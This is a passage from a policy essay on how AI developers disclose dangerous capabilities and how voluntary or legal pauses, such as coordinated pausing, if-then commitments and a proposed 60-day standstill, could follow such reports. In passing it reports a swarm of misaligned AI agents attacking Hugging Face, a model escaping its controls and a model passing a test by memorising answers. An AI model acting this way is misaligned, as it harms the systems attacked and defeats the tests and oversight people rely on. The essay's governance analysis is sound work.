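According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Anthropic's reason for not stopping alone is that doing so "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that society needs. This reply at least does what Rubel and colleagues ask of a responsible party, since the company gives its own reasons for its decision and people who reject them know whom to argue with.

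Others think the reasons create a further duty. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026), who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says he isn't sure what someone should do if they believe others will build the technology anyway. But he is confident that anyone who takes on the job must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. He complains that Amodei changed the subject when an interviewer asked him in September whether AI could kill all humans. If so, Anthropic warned its television audience less frankly than it warned the readers of its system card.

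### A report also proves what the developer knew

The main objection to calling disclosure "responsibility laundering" is that disclosure seems a poor way to escape responsibility. Rubel and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had access to the relevant facts. A developer that publishes a report on its model's hacking skill provides evidence that it had those facts.

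A lawsuit filed on November 12, 2026 shows how opponents can use such evidence. Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's unfair competition law. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on statements by the companies' leaders. It cites Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Amodei's estimate last year of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. The nonprofits agree with these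 warnings and argue that people who believe them must stop.

What the warning about insurance justifies also depends on its audience. An investor who reads it can decide not to buy the shares, so it is reasonable to expect investors to bear some of the financial risk it describes. A hospital patient has no comparable choice, so the prospectus doesn't make it reasonable to expect her to bear the risk of an attack.

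General warnings are weaker evidence than the complaint may suggest. Altman's 2015 remark doesn't establish what OpenAI knew about any particular model in 2026. A report that a finished model can break into hospital systems is far more specific, and would be much harder to explain away if someone then used the model to do so.

If plaintiffs can quote a company's warnings against it, its lawyers may advise it to warn less. The dissenting judge in the plastics press case worried about this. But saying little offers only limited protection. The complaint's quotation from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is far milder than Altman's or Amodei's, and the nonprofits sued Meta anyway. A silent company also still has its test results, which a court may order it to hand over. The tyre manufacturer in Texas had kept records of its own tests for more than 20 years by the time it lost.

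This suggests that the objection is half right. The developer becomes more responsible when it finds the capability, and disclosure makes that knowledge easier to prove. But disclosure can also mislead. On the day of the release, a report to an agency can lead the public to believe that someone else is handling the matter. The report becomes evidence against the developer only later, if an attack happens and somebody asks what the developer knew. After a reckless release that happens to do no harm, almost nobody will ask, and in the worst cases a court's verdict would come much too late to protect anyone.

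### Telling people who cannot act

Sometimes a developer can disclose only to people who cannot stop it. Whether the disclosure deceives them depends on what else the developer tells them.

Suppose the company with the hacking model announces that it has notified the national cybersecurity agency and is working closely with it. This might be true, but most readers would think the agency had approved the release. The company could instead say that it has told the agency, that the agency hasn't replied and has no power to delay the release, and that it is going ahead anyway, and explain why. It could also accept responsibility for what happens and ask for a law letting the agency delay such releases. Only the first announcement is responsibility laundering, although the agency has the same information and the same lack of power in both cases.

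In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a candid public petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. The signatories acknowledged that competitive pressure kept any single lab from slowing down alone. Lawfare reports that Anthropic has also admitted that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical skill to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or release. In his June essay, Amodei illustrated how slow governments are by comparing them to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. After these admissions, Anthropic can't credibly claim later that it thought somebody else was handling the problem.

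Disclosing a surprising capability does not make it acceptable to continue development, just as asking for stricter inspections does not entitle a leaking factory to leave its valve open. Developers do face one real obstacle to pausing together. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a lawsuit in September accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally coordinating a slowdown, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. This is a good reason to ask the government for legal protection before agreeing to a joint pause, but the suit concerns an alleged agreement, so it gives no company a reason not to pause by itself.

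Asking for restraint could also become a way of laundering responsibility, if a company requested only laws it didn't expect to pass and then blamed Congress for not passing them. Its actions in the meantime help show whether it is doing this. Anthropic's decision on November 30 to pause general releases of new advanced models counts in its favour, because no law required it, though the company can still train and use those models internally. Companies' responses to the bills before Congress should provide better evidence, because those that have asked for restraint will have to decide whether to support measures that would restrain them.

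## Making a report trigger a temporary halt

A developer can describe a danger candidly, ask for stricter laws and still keep building. Its report will pause development only if someone has arranged in advance for it to do so. Biologists twice combined a public warning with a halt, and people in AI have proposed several ways to do the same. These arrangements differ in what triggers the halt, who decides, what stops, how long it stops for, and what happens if nobody responds to the report.

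### Two halts in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about a new technique for joining DNA from different organisms and growing it in bacteria. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other inserted DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. They asked only for caution in experiments with DNA from animals themselves. The technique hadn't harmed anyone and the letter had no legal force, but scientists seem to have complied.

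The letter also called for an international meeting, so the halt had a likely end point from the start. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and set precautions for different kinds of experiments. Riskier work required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. Most of the deferred work could then go ahead, about seven months after the letter, though the participants agreed that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules for the research it funded.

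In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US advisory board wanted journals to leave out the methods. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced that they would stop such work for 60 days to give governments and others time to discuss it.

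Sixty days was far too short. Officials and scientists spent the time arguing about publication and reviewing laboratory safety and funding rules. The board dropped its objection in March after seeing revised papers, and journals had published both by June. The researchers ended the halt only in January 2013, a year after it began. They asked laboratories in countries that had not settled their rules to keep waiting, so a government's delay prolonged the halt for its own scientists. The United States was one of these countries and published its funding policy the following month.

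AI developers would find such a halt harder. The biologists could identify the risky experiments in advance and skip them, but a surprising capability may be a by-product of training that a developer wants to do for other reasons. Many of the biologists also depended on public funders, who could refuse money to anyone who ignored the rules. A pause in training would leave the weights on a company's servers, much as the H5N1 halt left the altered viruses in laboratory freezers.

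### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett's 2023 scheme would make one company's test result stop work at several. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work of their own.
4. The developer isolates the model, guards it more closely against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
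5. The developers resume once they reach certain safety thresholds.

The scheme comes in four versions. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary, and a company that carries on after hearing about the failure risks only public criticism. In another, the developers agree beforehand to pause, perhaps in a contract that makes a company liable if it doesn't. In a third, they all hire the same auditor, who tests their models and tells everyone when one fails. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

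Alaga and Schuett don't settle how badly a model must do to fail, which is the hardest practical question. They want a high threshold because pausing is so intrusive, but not so high that dangerous models pass. They also don't define which models count as "similar". A false alarm would be expensive because it stops everyone, although a company that was falling behind might welcome one. Suppose five developers each test four models a year, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one needless industry-wide pause in a year is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

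Developers can avoid some of the cost of a pause. Alaga and Schuett cite other researchers who advise developers to allow for pauses in their plans, find other uses for idle computing power and not promise release dates.

Competition law is a separate obstacle, because companies that agree to hold back products may be illegally restraining trade, even if they do it for safety. The September 2026 lawsuit over an alleged joint slowdown shows that this worry is realistic. The problem is most obvious for the version that relies on an agreement. Alaga and Schuett suggest that having a third party notify the other developers could avoid some of the difficulty. A legal duty to pause would probably avoid more of it, because each company would be following the law rather than an agreement with its rivals.

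Frontier developers don't seem to have adopted any version of this. The nearest thing to a joint commitment is a White House accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed that same month. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

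### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer on if-then commitments, published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes a rule that one developer could adopt alone or a regulator could enforce. Under this rule, if a model has a certain capability, the developer must delay release or development until certain safeguards are in place.

Karnofsky's main example of a tripwire is a model's ability to coach someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer whose model reached it could release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such help, and could store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. In practice, a developer that couldn't store the model safely would probably have to pause development when tests suggest the tripwire is near.

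The rule is an attractive compromise because people who expect the capability soon also expect safeguards soon, while sceptics can expect companies to do little more than run tests. The halt ends when the safeguards are ready, whether or not a regulator replies to the report. But unless a regulator enforces the rule, the developer decides whether they are ready.

The most informative test would check whether people without expertise could make and release a weapon with the model's help, but nobody can responsibly run it. The usual tests are much easier than the real task, so Karnofsky suggests a buffer that requires the safeguards once a model seems close to the tripwire. The buffer makes false alarms more likely, and a model can also cause one if it has merely memorised answers to similar questions.

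Tripwires can fail to cover surprising capabilities, as Anthropic's thresholds failed to cover hacking. A developer could reduce this problem by adding a general commitment, such as delaying release for a fixed time whenever testers find a severe danger that no tripwire covers.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic already had policies of this kind when Karnofsky wrote, and sixteen companies had said they would produce them. Some of the policies did not strictly require a pause. If a Google model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready, the company would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols". OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was partly the result of such a policy, but Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause by then. Companies have been more willing to keep the tests and thresholds than the commitment to pause.

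### Amodei's two essays

In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting AI development to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of misaligned AI agents. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

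He proposed that each frontier company host embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first of these. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. But the September plan doesn't let them stop anything.

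In the November essay, Amodei outlines legislation that would let the government block the training and internal use of frontier models as well as their release. In June he had proposed only a power over releases. The legislation has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Under the pacing element, officials could block models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is close to a legally binding if-then commitment. Anthropic had abandoned its own voluntary one nine months earlier.

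The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models' capabilities. An agency could lengthen the period substantially. The wait would begin when the company finished the model, whether or not anyone had noticed anything dangerous. This is an advantage over rules that depend on a test result, because a company could not avoid the wait by not testing. But people could still argue under the proposal over which models count as significantly more capable.

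Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later ones more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company is also voluntarily moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work, and has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei said the postponement was mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and that no particular incident had caused it.

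These measures may delay AI progress by less than their lengths suggest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If companies waited 60 to 90 days after every improvement from January 2027, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two months later. Waiting 14 days each time would delay it by about two weeks. Postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is so short probably because research continues in the meantime, so the run starts later but with better methods. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

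In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14-day wait. He calculates that even if six more generations of models remain before humans lose control, the waits would add up to only 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer period unless its competitors do. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that. His side calls its position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", which would combine disclosure with a unilateral pause.

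Lifland also wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, but mainly to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. He supports giving the government the power to block models, although he expects bitter arguments over individual decisions. For now, he would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than have officials judge whether each model's safeguards are good enough.

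Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disputes the assumption behind the whole approach, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small, and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Amodei believes that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz answers that leading also pushes rivals to build superintelligence faster, and that Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate. He agrees with Amodei that federal rules should leave states free to go further, and that following the federal rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued.

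Mowshowitz's objection is strongest against a halt that ends automatically. If researchers don't know how to make a model safe, they may know little more after 60 days. A halt of fixed length is more useful for a task with a foreseeable end, such as repairing a containment system or patching known flaws.

### OpenAI's counterpart

OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. On September 10 it asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment, incident reports and evaluations that models would have to pass before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two days later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too, in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026).

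In November its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a common measure of progress that could inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that industry limits could be based partly on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that gives one piece of text a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options each time. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, though they show competitors where the company stands.

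A limit of this kind could take effect before anyone found a dangerous skill, but it wouldn't show which skills a model has. Because it applies to the model after the initial training on text, it would also miss abilities that come from later reinforcement learning, which may be where Mythos Preview got its talent for hacking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes perplexity as one good candidate among the several measures needed. He quotes a METR researcher who isn't sure it is the right measure for pacing but thinks it is much better than computing power alone, because so much recent progress comes from using that power more efficiently.

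On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and people's own abilities grew. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), companies would need safeguards in place before each increase. This resembles a series of if-then commitments that the whole industry would share.

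It is hard to get the industry to share them. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry has discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds that nobody yet knows what pacing means in practice. He wants people to work out the mechanisms now, before a frightened government adopts a bad one.

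| Arrangement | Trigger | Who decides | What stops | How long | If nobody replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 call | Worry about two kinds of experiment | Scientists | Those experiments | About seven months for most | Not applicable; the scientists met to decide |
| H5N1 halt | Two completed experiments | Flu researchers | Similar experiments | 60 days planned, a year in practice | Laboratories in that country wait |
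| Coordinated pausing | A failed test at any developer | Developers, an auditor or the law | Training, release and related publications | Until safety thresholds are met | The reporting developer stays paused |
| If-then commitment | A model at or near a tripwire | The developer or a regulator | Release, and development if necessary | Until safeguards are ready | No effect |
| Amodei's proposed wait | A significantly more capable model | Lawmakers and an agency | Using it to improve later models | 60 to 90 days at first | The wait ends on schedule |
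| Anthropic's experiment | A model that advances the frontier | Anthropic | Using it to improve later models | 14 days | The wait ends on schedule |
| OpenAI's limits | Reaching an agreed level | Not settled | Going beyond that level | Until safeguards are ready | Not settled |

### A standstill and its default

None of these AI proposals gives an authority a fixed time to answer a report about a particular capability. A standstill would do that. Suppose a law creates an agency with expert staff and power over training, internal use and release. A developer that confirms a surprising capability must report it within three days. For the next 60 days, it may not release the model, put it to new internal uses, or continue training it or its successor. It may still run safety tests and let defenders use the model to protect their systems. The agency can end the standstill early, or object in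 writing and keep the halt in place.

The law must also settle what happens on day 61 if the agency has done neither. It could let the developer resume by default or make it wait for permission. American drug law uses both approaches. A company may start a drug trial 30 days after filing its plans unless the FDA objects, but it may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

A slow regulator might receive 12 reports a year and be able to review only eight. If developers may resume by default, four reports a year go unreviewed, and a company might time a worrying report for the regulator's busiest month. If developers must wait for a review, the backlog grows by four reports a year. After three years it reaches 12, and a new report waits about 18 months. Officials may not hurry, because the public would blame them for approving a model that caused a disaster but would hardly notice if a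 useful one arrived late.

The better default for an unanswered report depends mainly on how bad and how reversible the harm would be. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm if the developer resumes with a dangerous model, *c* the monthly loss from delaying a harmless one, and *W* the extra months before the agency answers. The expected loss is *pH* from resuming and (1 − *p*)*cW* from waiting. The earlier example of option value had *p* = 0.1, *H* = 70 and a loss of 2 units for every three months of delay. The expected loss is then 7 units from resuming and 0.6 a month from waiting, so waiting is better unless the agency takes more than about 11.7 extra months. If the developer could undo most of the damage, so that *H* was 10, waiting would be better only if the agency answered within about 1.7 extra months. The calculation assumes that the agency eventually decides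 correctly and that no rival causes the harm anyway.

A false alarm causes less delay if developers may resume by default. Suppose staff discover on day 20 that the model passed the test only because it had memorised the answers. The developer sends a correction and waits at most another 40 days. If developers instead need the agency's approval to resume, a harmless model has to wait behind the dangerous ones. The agency could promise to answer corrections within ten days, but then companies would be tempted to "correct" true alarms as well. Embedded evaluators could help by checking the corrections. The law could also let them file the original report, so that a company couldn't prevent the halt by not reporting.

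Suppose a rival abroad is four months behind and ignores the standstill. If the developer makes no progress during those 60 days, its lead shrinks to about two months. If the wait were 18 months, the rival would overtake it long before the agency answered. Leicht thinks that halting and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder, and wait-by-default carries much more of that risk. The law could require the agency to review any standstill within ten days once a rival released an equally dangerous model. The agency, not the developer, should judge whether the models are equally dangerous, because a company that wants to resume will find a rival to cite.

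The law would also need to require every domestic frontier developer to have its models tested, preferably by outsiders. Otherwise only the companies that tested carefully would have to stop.

Lawmakers could set different defaults for different activities. Developers could resume training and limited internal use after 60 days without a response, but need permission to publish weights, because published weights can't be recalled. For a release on the company's own servers, the default could depend on whether defenders can fix the reported problem in time. Training would also need permission if the report concerned a model that had escaped its controls, because such a model could cause harm before any release.

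A developer that resumes because nobody answered its report should say so publicly. Its own duty to prevent harm may require it to keep waiting even after the law lets it resume.

A company could adopt the resume-by-default version now, without a new law. In its safety policy, it could promise to wait 60 days after reporting a surprising capability, name who receives the report, and let an outside evaluator start the waiting period. This wait would be more than four times as long as Anthropic's current one and would also stop training and release, so it would cost far more. A testing institute with no power to block the model could then at least finish its work before the developer decided whether to resume.
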